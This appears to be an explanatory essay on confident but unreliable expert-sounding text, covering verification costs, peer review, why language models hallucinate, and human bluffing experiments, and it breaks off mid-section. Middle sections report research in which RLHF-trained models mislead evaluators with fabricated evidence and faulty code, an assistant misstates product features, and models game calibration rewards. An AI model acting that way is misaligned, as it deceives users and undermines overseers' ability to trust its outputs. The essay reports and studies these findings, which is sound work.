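# Confident but unreliable expert-sounding text: how its errors are found, and whether review can keep pace with its volume

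## What is unreliable expert-sounding text, and what does checking it involve?

Unreliable expert-sounding text has the vocabulary, structure and assurance of expert writing, but its claims are true less often than readers would expect from its style. People have long written such text, and language models have made it easy to produce. These are AI systems trained to predict and produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model can write a plausible literature review, legal brief or bug report in minutes, and because of how developers train it, the prose sounds much the same whether or not the claims are true.

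Someone has to find out which claims in expert-sounding text are reliable. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that this checking is now the bottleneck in science. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise, labour and time, which kept out much careless work. Models have removed much of that effort but have reduced the work of checking by less.

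### Four questions that people run together

Readability, a confident tone, AI authorship and truth are separate properties of a text. Knowing whether a text has one of them does not settle whether it has any of the others.

Fluency is how easily a text reads. Readers can judge it without knowing anything about the subject, and they tend to take it as a sign of truth. Confidence is how firmly a text states its claims ("causes" is more confident than "may contribute to"). It helps readers only when it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the accuracy of the claims. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it rains on about eighty of them.

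Judges mix up these questions even when a form lists them separately. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had three academics score chatbot answers on criteria such as correctness, depth and consistency. The academics confused correctness with depth or with being up to date, and one of them marked down a clear and complete answer for being too brief. The study is tiny, but one of its examples is useful despite the small sample. The researchers asked about an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels in April 2025, which never took place. Google's Gemini described the summit's outcomes and attached credible references, all on related topics.

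A false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, uses the term for both output that is factually wrong and output that departs from the material the user supplied. So a model that summarises a contract and adds a clause the contract lacks has hallucinated, even if most contracts of that type contain the clause.

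Whether an AI wrote a text is also a separate question from whether the text is reliable, since plenty of machine-written text is accurate. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), a paper on detecting AI authorship, also checked the explanations that four models gave for their guesses. A model with web search looked up 5,414 outside facts from those explanations and found support for 95.9% of them. The checking model had written some of the explanations itself, so this figure may be too high. AI systems do worse on harder assignments. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) examined long research reports that 2025 systems had written on specialist questions. They found that 27.0% of the sampled claims lacked support, though they had deliberately picked important and risky claims.

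Plenty of human text is also wrong. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled studies of medical writing published between 1984 and 2022, almost all of it older than ChatGPT. In about one in six citations, the cited work did not fully support the author's claim. None of these percentages can be used to rank people against models, because each comes from a different kind of claim and a different test. They do show that we can't assume a text is false just because a machine wrote it.

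### A paragraph with five faults

Three more terms describe the work of checking. Recall is the share of existing errors that a checker finds. A reviewer who catches five of the twenty errors in a manuscript has a recall of 25%. Precision is the share of the checker's objections that identify real errors. If that reviewer raised ten objections to catch those five errors, precision is 50%. Verification cost is the time, skill and money needed to establish whether a claim is true. It can range from a minute's search to find out whether a book exists to a clinical trial to find out whether a drug works.

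The following invented paragraph imitates a passage from a review article on misquotation in medicine and contains five faults. One of its two sources is real, so anyone can check the corrections.

> *Invented example:* Misquotation remains a serious problem in medical publishing. Baethge and Jergas pooled 46 studies and found that 19.6% of quotations were incorrect. They also found that error rates have fallen steadily since the 1990s. Lindqvist and Amadi (2021) reported a similar decline in their audit of 312 cardiology articles. Since journals with higher impact factors have lower error rates, the stricter peer review at those journals evidently removes misquotations before publication. A reader of any medical journal should expect roughly one quotation in five to be wrong.

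The times below are rough estimates for a checker who knows the field.

The wrong number is the easiest to catch. The true figure, 16.9%, is in the abstract, and the article is free to read, so the check takes a minute or two. Converted numbers take longer. Huang and colleagues made test errors modelled on real failures of AI systems. In one, they changed "about one ARG per 1,000 bacterial cells" (an ARG is an antibiotic resistance gene) to one in every 300 while converting the figure to a percentage. A checker has to redo the arithmetic to find the error.

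Lindqvist and Amadi is an invented citation, a reference to a work that does not exist. The checker searches for the title and authors in catalogues of scholarly work such as Crossref or OpenAlex and compares the results with the reference. *CiteAudit* (2026) used the same two steps to build a test set of real and false references, with a search model gathering the records and people comparing them. A genuine reference usually turns up within a minute, but a missing one may take ten, because the checker must first rule out a misspelt name, an obscure book chapter or an unpublished thesis. Invented citations are older than AI. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, that cited sources may be misquoted, unreliable "and occasionally even imaginary".

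The claim about falling error rates cites a real source, so it passes the catalogue search. But Baethge and Jergas found no fall (the slope of their trend line was −0.002, p = 0.85). To catch this, a checker has to obtain the source, find the passage that bears on the claim and compare the two. Here the abstract is enough. More often the check takes ten minutes to half an hour, and the first obstacle is access. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, built a tool that fetches free copies of cited works. It obtained 57.6% of 992 references overall but only 35% in biomedicine, and most of the rest were behind paywalls. Finding the passage also takes a lot of time. When Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, linked each sentence of a news summary to the exact words supporting it, people checked each claim in less than a third of the time.

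Checking a catalogue or source text won't expose the invalid inference. Its premise is correct, since Baethge and Jergas did find somewhat lower error rates in journals with higher impact factors (a correlation of −0.253). But this doesn't show that peer review is the cause, because those journals may simply attract authors who quote more carefully. A trained reader can see this gap in a few minutes, though an untrained one may never notice it. Checking whether the conclusion is true anyway would take at least an afternoon, because somebody would have to look for studies that compared manuscripts before and after review.

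The last kind of error is the omitted caveat. The individual studies disagreed so widely that a new one could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%, and Baethge and Jergas advise against relying on the exact estimate. The phrase "any medical journal" omits this caveat. Omissions are hard to check because the text contains nothing to look up. The checker has to read the whole source, perhaps for an hour, and notice what the summary left out. If the missing caveat is in a paper the author never cited, the search has no clear stopping point. Huang and colleagues found that a single hard claim in a research report could take hours to resolve, and one report can contain hundreds of claims.

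The five sentences are similar in tone and length, and nothing about the faults that take the most work to find would prompt a hurried checker to slow down. Someone who spends ten minutes on the paragraph will probably correct the number, query Lindqvist and Amadi, and believe they have checked it. Ma also finds that the most work lies in checking validity, meaning whether the evidence and reasoning really support the claim. Prose leaves most of the links between claims and evidence implicit, so each new checker has to reconstruct them.

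### Who checks, and what they take on trust

Readers are the largest group of checkers, but they are only asked to decide whether to rely on the text. Most assume that the references exist and that someone has already looked at them. Readers who do check work slowly. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used software to help them check articles based on data. They reached an average of 6.0 verdicts each in sessions that averaged 24.3 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict, including reading time.

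An editor or a moderator has usually seen a text before it reaches readers. Moderation is the light screening that a preprint server (a site where researchers post papers before peer review) applies before posting. A journal editor screens a little more closely and can desk-reject a paper, which means turning it away before any reviewer sees it. Both check whether the submission is in scope, complete and recognisably research, but neither is expected to test the findings. Under the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026), editors may ask which authors had access to the data and took part in the analysis, but an editor who gets a satisfactory answer still takes the data on trust. Moderators sometimes rely on peer review to do the checking first. Ma recounts that in October 2025 the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv stopped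 accepting survey articles that had not already been peer reviewed, because AI had made papers without new results so quick to write.

So peer reviewers do most of the checking. Journals and conferences ask them to judge whether a paper is new, whether it matters and whether its claims follow from its evidence. *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey on the cost of peer review, reports a median of four hours for a first review. *Inside The Unjournal* (Reinstein, 2025) reports a median of eight hours, with a range from three to 32, for reviews at The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research papers.

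Reviewers' reasons for rejecting papers show what they do with those hours. Bogner and Verdecchia (2026) surveyed 120 reviewers for *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*. Of these, 101 named weak methods as a frequent reason for rejection, 76 named an unclear contribution and 67 named too little novelty. Four wrote in ungrounded claims under "other". More than half of the 120 also said that papers too far from their expertise kept them from reviewing well. This matters most for the invalid inference and the missing caveat, the two faults in the example that only an expert can catch.

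Reviewers take the data, and mostly the references, on trust. Mocan and colleagues note that reviewers rarely verify whether a cited work supports the sentence that cites it. Reviewers don't have enough time to do so for every citation. The manuscripts Mocan and colleagues tested had a median of about 60 claims with citations. The readers above needed four minutes per verdict, so checking every claim would take the entire four hours of a typical review and leave no time for the methods. In a trial for *FactReview* (2026), a tool that assists reviewers, graduate students with reviewing experience listed the claims in papers from their own research areas and marked 53.6% of them "Unverified".

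A reviewer can spot-check a few claims and infer how reliable the rest are. Bańka (2026) shows in *More Claims, Less Evidence* how that inference weakens as a text gets longer. Suppose a manuscript makes 50 claims, five of them false, and the reviewer checks five at random. The reviewer will find no errors about 58% of the time. Adding 50 true claims to the manuscript raises that chance to 77%. A model can generate such padding with almost no effort from the writer.

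Readers, editors and reviewers rely on the author to have read the works in the reference list and done the analysis in the methods section. ICMJE (2025) added guidance on authors' responsibility for the accuracy of their references. An author who pastes in a model's paragraph without reading it skips a check that later checks depend on.

Replicators check a paper last and take the least on trust. They run the authors' code on the authors' data, or repeat the study and collect new data. This is usually the first chance anyone has to discover that the code does not match the described method, or that the stated procedure never produced the reported results. Ma lists both among the failures that AI-generated papers have introduced. Replicators still have to assume that the authors really collected the data, if they reuse it, or that the written method is complete, if they repeat the study.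 Replication can take weeks or months, and few papers are ever replicated.

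## Why do language models write confidently when they are wrong?

Developers train a language model in two stages, and confident errors can come from either. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it with further examples and rewards for good answers, and check its progress with standard tests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that false statements arise in pretraining and survive post-training because those tests reward guessing.

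### Rare facts in familiar phrasing

Pretraining teaches a model which text is likely. Much of this depends on patterns, such as spelling, grammar, the layout of a reference and the tone of a medical review, which models see constantly and reproduce almost without fault. Birthdays follow no such pattern and can't be worked out from a person's name or career, so a model can only get them from documents that state them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

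When a model gives a wrong date for someone's birthday, it sounds as certain as it would if the date were right, because documents that mention birthdays state them without hedging. The model has learned the form of the sentence but not the date. Invented citations probably arise in the same way. References follow a regular format, but no pattern shows which authors wrote which title in which year.

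Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a mathematical bound by comparing writing with an easier task, which is labelling statements as valid or wrong. Suppose half the statements on a list are true and half are random errors. Any language model can sort them: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly will also write falsehoods, and the share of false output is at least about twice the share of sorting mistakes. So a model that mislabels 10% of the list should produce errors at least 20% of the time. (The full formula subtracts two terms. They are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is well calibrated, as pretrained models tend to be.)

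For facts without a pattern, a model's minimum error rate depends on how many of those facts are rare. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. When many names appear only once in a sample, many others are probably missing from it, and the model has no information about their birthdays.

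This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The theory also defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in the earlier framework that Kalai and colleagues build on, a fact is whatever the source documents could contain. For a model trained on Wikipedia, every statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even a true one.

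Other errors come from a weak method rather than a missing fact, and better models avoid them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word letter by letter before answering, correctly answers "1".

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know". But most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

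"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1−*t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns an average of *p* − (1−*p*) × *t*/(1−*t*) points, so it scores higher on average than "I don't know" only when *p* is greater than *t*.

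With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2). At 80% confidence, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, which is better than the 0 points for "I don't know". At 70%, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so "I don't know" is better.

The rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly, and each has a one in four chance of guessing right on any of the other 40. One model always guesses, so on average it gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The other answers only the 60 and declines the rest, so it gets 60 right and none wrong.

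| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 60 |

Ordinary scoring ranks the model with 30 false answers first. Many earlier tests of hallucination also penalised errors, but the model was rarely told how large the penalty was. When the penalty is stated, the same model can answer freely if it is small and hold back if it is large. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, Nature, May 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, calls tests with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations. It recommends that developers convert existing tests to this format, because tests made specially for hallucination rarely reach the leaderboards.

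The account of post-training is an argument about incentives, but testing a model does not itself change it. OpenAI employs three of the paper's four authors, and its plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Better evidence comes from training experiments that use the same right-or-wrong scoring as a reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, this way and averaged its results over four sets of factual questions. Before the training, it answered 32.1% of questions correctly and 53.1% wrongly, and declined the rest. Afterwards it never declined, and it answered 36.7% correctly and 63.3% wrongly, which is about two extra wrong answers for every extra correct one.

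Letting a model look things up doesn't remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing. When Wei and colleagues gave the untrained Llama model retrieved documents, its share of correct answers rose to 37.7%, but 54.1% of its answers were still wrong.

### Does training on human approval make errors harder to spot?

Developers also train models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. Raters who miss an error will rate the answer as highly as a correct one, so RLHF could in principle favour errors that are hard to see.

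*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two models, both small and old by today's standards. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. For each task, the evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which.

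After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the answers, though the answers were hardly more correct. On reading tasks, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. On programming tasks, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently after RLHF. Before, it had sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote for them.

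But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a serious flaw in the reading experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the passages. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its reward mainly by sounding convincing.

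Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. The newer model did not show the original pattern even with the shortened passages, which suggests that the first result was fragile. However, they repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human evaluations. The programming result may be more reliable. Its training code also cut short about a third of the problems, but Chandna and colleagues write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that effect.

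In a reply in the same post, the original researchers stand by their claim. They point out that training software commonly shortens inputs and that human raters don't have time to read long articles either. Their experiment is weak evidence about RLHF in general, but it is still informative about what can happen when whoever gives the reward can't check the answer, as may well be true of raters of specialist prose.

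Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested whether a model's claims still match the information it was given after the model has been through RLHF. They define "bullshit" as statements made with indifference to the truth. In their main experiment, a shopping assistant helped customers who wanted a particular feature and could see only the prices. The assistant had data showing that the cheapest product had the feature, data showing that it didn't, or no data on the feature. When the data showed that the feature was absent, Llama-3-8B claimed it was present 11.8% of the time before RLHF aimed at customer satisfaction and 67.9% of the time afterward. When it had no data on the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

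Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions and used the probability it gave to "true" as its internal estimate. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between these estimates and the model's claims, so it is 0 when the claims follow the estimates perfectly and 1 when the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, which means the model's statements to customers followed its estimates less closely after training. The model could still produce those estimates when asked directly, so the training had not simply confused it.

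RLHF also changed which statements did the most damage. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading statement worsened the customers' purchases. One kind is paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements, often by omitting a caveat. Its estimated harm nearly doubled after RLHF, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the harm from unverified claims hardly changed.

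These results come from small models that the researchers rewarded for immediate customer satisfaction. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, misleading statements of each kind rose by only about 8% to 10%. An AI model labelled the statements, and when people labelled the same kinds of statement, they agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance.

### Training models to decline, to state their confidence and to show their work

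The most direct remedy is to change the reward. Wei and colleagues also trained the Llama model with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. Compared with right-or-wrong scoring, false answers fell from 63.3% to 20.5% and correct answers fell from 36.7% to 31.0%. Of the questions it attempted, the model got 60% right, up from 37%. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. After training, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in one set and 27.5% in another, mostly ones it would have got wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

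Rewarding models for declining to answer can also make them decline too often. *KARL* (2026) describes models that start doing this early in training and never recover. This kind of training compares several answers to the same question, so if every answer is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for declining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

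A model can also answer every question and say how sure it is. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted a penalty for misplaced confidence. The penalty, called the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. A wrong answer with 90% confidence therefore scores −0.81, and a wrong answer with 10% confidence scores −0.01. A right answer with 90% confidence scores 0.99.

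Compared with ordinary right-or-wrong training, this method cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3 on questions like those in the training set. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1%, against 63.0% with ordinary training). On six sets of questions unlike the training set, the gap fell only from 46 points to 21, so a reader who saw "90% sure" on such a question would still have reason to doubt it.

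The choice of penalty matters because some formulas reward deliberate mistakes. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right. With the Brier penalty, an honest attempt scores 0.25 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero. With the logarithmic penalty, which is also common, the honest attempt scores about −0.19, so the deliberate mistake scores higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that this is a practical danger, because models learned to game the reward on realistic datasets when the credit for a right answer varied with the stated confidence.

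Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a stronger model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems and a weaker one judged them. The researchers rewarded the stronger model for correct solutions that the weaker one accepted. To make the weaker model a better judge, they also trained the stronger one to fool it with wrong solutions. The solutions became easier to follow, but the stronger model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer.

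### Rarer errors, and perhaps subtler ones

Current models make far fewer factual errors than those of a year ago. In November 2025, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer does not lower it. At launch, the best models scored just above 0, which means they were wrong almost as often as they were right. According to Artificial Analysis, the top score reached 33 by March 2026 and was 44 in September. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) with 67, even though this version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

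Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, so its net score of 67 means that it answered about 12% incorrectly. It declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%. Of the questions it didn't get right, it therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half. Two versions of Gemini 4 did so for only 4% of the questions they didn't get right, the lowest rate in the ranking. A model that declines nearly everything will also have a low rate, so the rate needs to be read alongside accuracy.

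The evidence is less clear on whether the remaining errors are subtler. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get frequently mentioned facts wrong. The remaining errors should therefore mostly concern obscure points, which fewer readers can correct from memory. The experiments on human approval also suggest that the remaining errors are subtler, but they used small models under unusual conditions. Short factual questions can't settle this because they don't test for omitted caveats or invalid inferences.

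Longer documents are also more likely to contain at least one error, even when errors are rare. If a model got 1% of cited claims wrong and the errors were independent, a manuscript with 60 cited claims, about the median in Mocan and colleagues' test, would have about a 45% chance of containing at least one error.

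## How does it differ from human bluffing and misleading expertise?

People bluffed in lecture halls, courtrooms and journals long before language models existed, and experiments on how well bluffing works help explain why readers trust a model's prose. But several of the signs that expose a human bluffer are missing when a model writes the text, while a few others are easier to find.

### Lying, bluffing and the word "bullshit"

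The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit*, separated bluffing from lying. Liars care about the truth because they are trying to lead people away from it, while bullshitters say whatever serves their purpose, such as sounding well informed, without caring whether it is correct. A review in the magazine Philosophy Now notes that bullshit, unlike a lie, can therefore happen to be true. A consultant who makes up a market forecast to fill a slide is bullshitting even if the forecast comes true.

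In 2024 the philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this account to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They objected to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. In their view, a model produces true and false sentences by the same process, which is designed to produce plausible text. They called speech without concern for truth "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They concluded that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, and that whether it is also hard depends on whether a model can have intentions.

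One objection to calling model output "bullshit" is that only a speaker who could care about the truth can be indifferent to it. A broken thermometer gives wrong readings, but nobody accuses it of not caring about the temperature. If models are like thermometers, the word adds blame without explaining anything, and the blame belongs to developers or to whoever passes the text on. Defenders of the term can answer that "soft bullshit" requires only a lack of concern for the truth, which a thermometer and a model may share. But the term then applies so broadly that it means much less.

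Another objection is that "indifferent to truth" describes pretraining better than it describes a finished model. Wei and colleagues made a model give far fewer false answers by changing the reward, so training can change how much a model's answers depend on what is true. The Bullshit Index from Liang and colleagues measures this indifference as a matter of degree, which training on human approval can increase. On balance, the phrase is fair for some models in some situations but is a poor description of models in general.

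Frankfurt's account of bullshit applies much more easily to people who submit a model's text without reading it than to the model itself. These people are capable of caring whether the text is true, and they have chosen not to find out.

### What audiences accept from a confident speaker

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired a distinguished-looking actor, named him Dr. Myron L. Fox and gave him an impressive false biography. He lectured on mathematical game theory in the education of physicians, a subject he knew nothing about. According to Armstrong (1980), the talk consisted of double talk, false logic, contradictions and references to unrelated topics. It lasted an hour, followed by 30 minutes of discussion. The three audiences totalled 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. They rated the lecture clear and stimulating, and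 none of them realised it was nonsense. Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, adds that the experimenters had contrived the question time too.

The questionnaire made this result look stronger than it is. Commenters on the forum post *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* point out that its questions covered whether the speaker seemed interested in his subject and presented it in an interesting way, but not whether listeners had understood him, so a listener could honestly praise his manner without having followed anything. *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) repeated the experiment with the original video and asked students directly what they had learned. They enjoyed the lecture as much as the first audiences had, but did not believe it had taught them anything.

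A better experiment varied the content of a lecture as well as its delivery. According to its abstract, reprinted in the magazine Discover, 207 students rated a lecture and then took a 26-item test on it. When the delivery was dull, students gave lower ratings to lectures that covered less. When it was engaging, their ratings no longer reflected how much the lecture covered. Students did learn more from the engaging lectures, as their higher test scores showed.

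Confidence has a similar effect. In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Paul Price and Eric Stone asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. An early account of the work, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), reports that the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one. Students also thought that this adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had been right more often. Price and Stone call this tendency to infer knowledge from confidence the confidence heuristic.

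Confidence can make a speaker less credible once people see a mistake. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues had 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript, as Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. The key witness was either certain or unsure, and in half the versions the witness got the time of a thief's departure wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the certain witness more credible without the error and the unsure witness more credible with it. In a second experiment, 103 people read conflicting testimony from two witnesses to a car accident. They believed the more confident witness at first, but favoured the other after learning that both had been wrong about something else that day. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney and colleagues conclude that people judge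 how well a witness's confidence matches the facts.

How easily people can check a claim may explain why these findings appear to conflict. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs, with a prize for accuracy. A fictional adviser gave each participant estimates with either about 95% or about 30% confidence, and was either right five times in a row or wrong five times in a row. When 184 participants learned the true weights free of charge, they rated the confident adviser who was wrong least credible.

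In a second experiment with 377 people, some participants never learned the true weights. On average, they moved their estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure and 60% of the way towards an unsure one's, whether or not the adviser was right. Others could give up one lottery ticket per photograph to find out how accurate the adviser had been. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53% did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one.

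This is close to the position of someone reading a specialist article, who can check almost any claim, but only with effort. The people who most needed to check a confident adviser were less likely to pay to do so. However, Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who think reflectively regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation is very certain.

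Many people who mislead others are also sincere. In an experiment by Stav Atir, David Dunning and Emily Rosenzweig, 100 people rated their knowledge of personal finance and their familiarity with 15 financial terms. The researchers had invented three of the terms, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". Their paper, *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, reports that people who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. In another group of 49, who were warned that some terms were fictitious, the self-declared experts still overclaimed.

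Atir and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose by giving some people an easy geography quiz that made them feel knowledgeable, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*. These people then claimed to know more nonexistent places, such as Cashmere, Oregon, than people who had taken a hard quiz or no quiz. Gemini's description of an AI summit that never took place resembles this, since the question falsely implied that the summit had happened and the answer supplied typical details. A specialist reviewing a manuscript may likewise feel that an invented term sounds familiar and read on.

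### Two hoaxes on journals

Hoaxers have also tested editors. In 1996 the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published a parody by the physicist Alan Sokal. It used the vocabulary of literary theory to argue that physical reality is a social construct, and it mixed nonsense about quantum gravity with genuine quotations from well-known thinkers. Sokal revealed the hoax himself. He also sent the journal an afterword explaining why he had written the parody, which it rejected for failing to meet its intellectual standards. The hoax showed that one journal could accept nonsense in a familiar style, but it can't show how often this happens, because there was only one paper and the journal did not send submissions to outside reviewers at the time.

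John Bohannon's 2013 experiment was larger than Sokal's. For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, published in Science, he wrote a program that filled in a template: molecule X from lichen species Y inhibits the growth of cancer cell Z. The program produced hundreds of papers with different molecules, lichens and cells, but the same data and fatal flaws. According to a caption, the effect grew with the dose, but the graph showed the same effect at every dose. The treated cells had also received a lot of alcohol, which kills cells, and the comparison cells had not. In a second experiment, on whether the molecule strengthens radiotherapy, the comparison cells received no radiation. Two groups of molecular biologists at Harvard helped Bohannon make the flaws both obvious and dull.

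He sent one paper to each of 304 open-access journals, which charge authors a fee to publish. Of these, 157 accepted it, 98 rejected it, 29 appeared to be abandoned, and 20 were still considering it when Science went to press. Only 106 journals showed any sign of having reviewed the paper, and 70% of those accepted it. Most of the reviews dealt with layout, formatting and language. Reviewers commented on the scientific problems in just 36 cases, and in 16 of these the editor accepted the paper anyway.

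These figures don't describe peer review as a whole. Well over a third of the publishers came from a list of suspected "predatory" publishers, and 82% of those that reached a decision accepted the paper. The rate was 45% for publishers in a respected directory of open-access journals, which is still high for a paper with such obvious faults. The biologist Björn Brembs noted that Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, so the experiment can't show that open-access journals do worse. It shows most clearly that a paper that looks like research can be accepted when the journal earns a fee for accepting it and nobody reads it closely.

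### Why polished writing used to be informative

Readers who can't check everything look for signs of quality, and good technical prose has long been one of them. It worked as a sign because it took effort to write, and more effort for people who didn't know the subject. Suppose any author would spend up to 20 hours to get a publication. Someone who knows the field can write a polished manuscript in 10 hours, while someone who doesn't needs 40, because they first have to learn the vocabulary and the literature. Only the first author will write one. Economists call this costly signalling. If a model cuts the time to two hours for both, both will write polished manuscripts.

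Language models can make good writing a much weaker sign of sound work. Suppose that half of all manuscripts are sound, and that 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the weak ones are well written. A well-written manuscript then has an 80% chance of being sound. If models raise the well-written share to 95% of sound manuscripts and 90% of weak ones, that chance falls to 51%, barely above the 50% for manuscripts overall.

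Before language models, polished writing carried some information about the quality of research, although it never guaranteed that a claim was true and it unfairly penalised good scientists who wrote in a second language. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether it still does. They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). To estimate which authors had started using language models, they compared the words in each abstract with those in older human-written abstracts and in GPT-3.5 rewrites.

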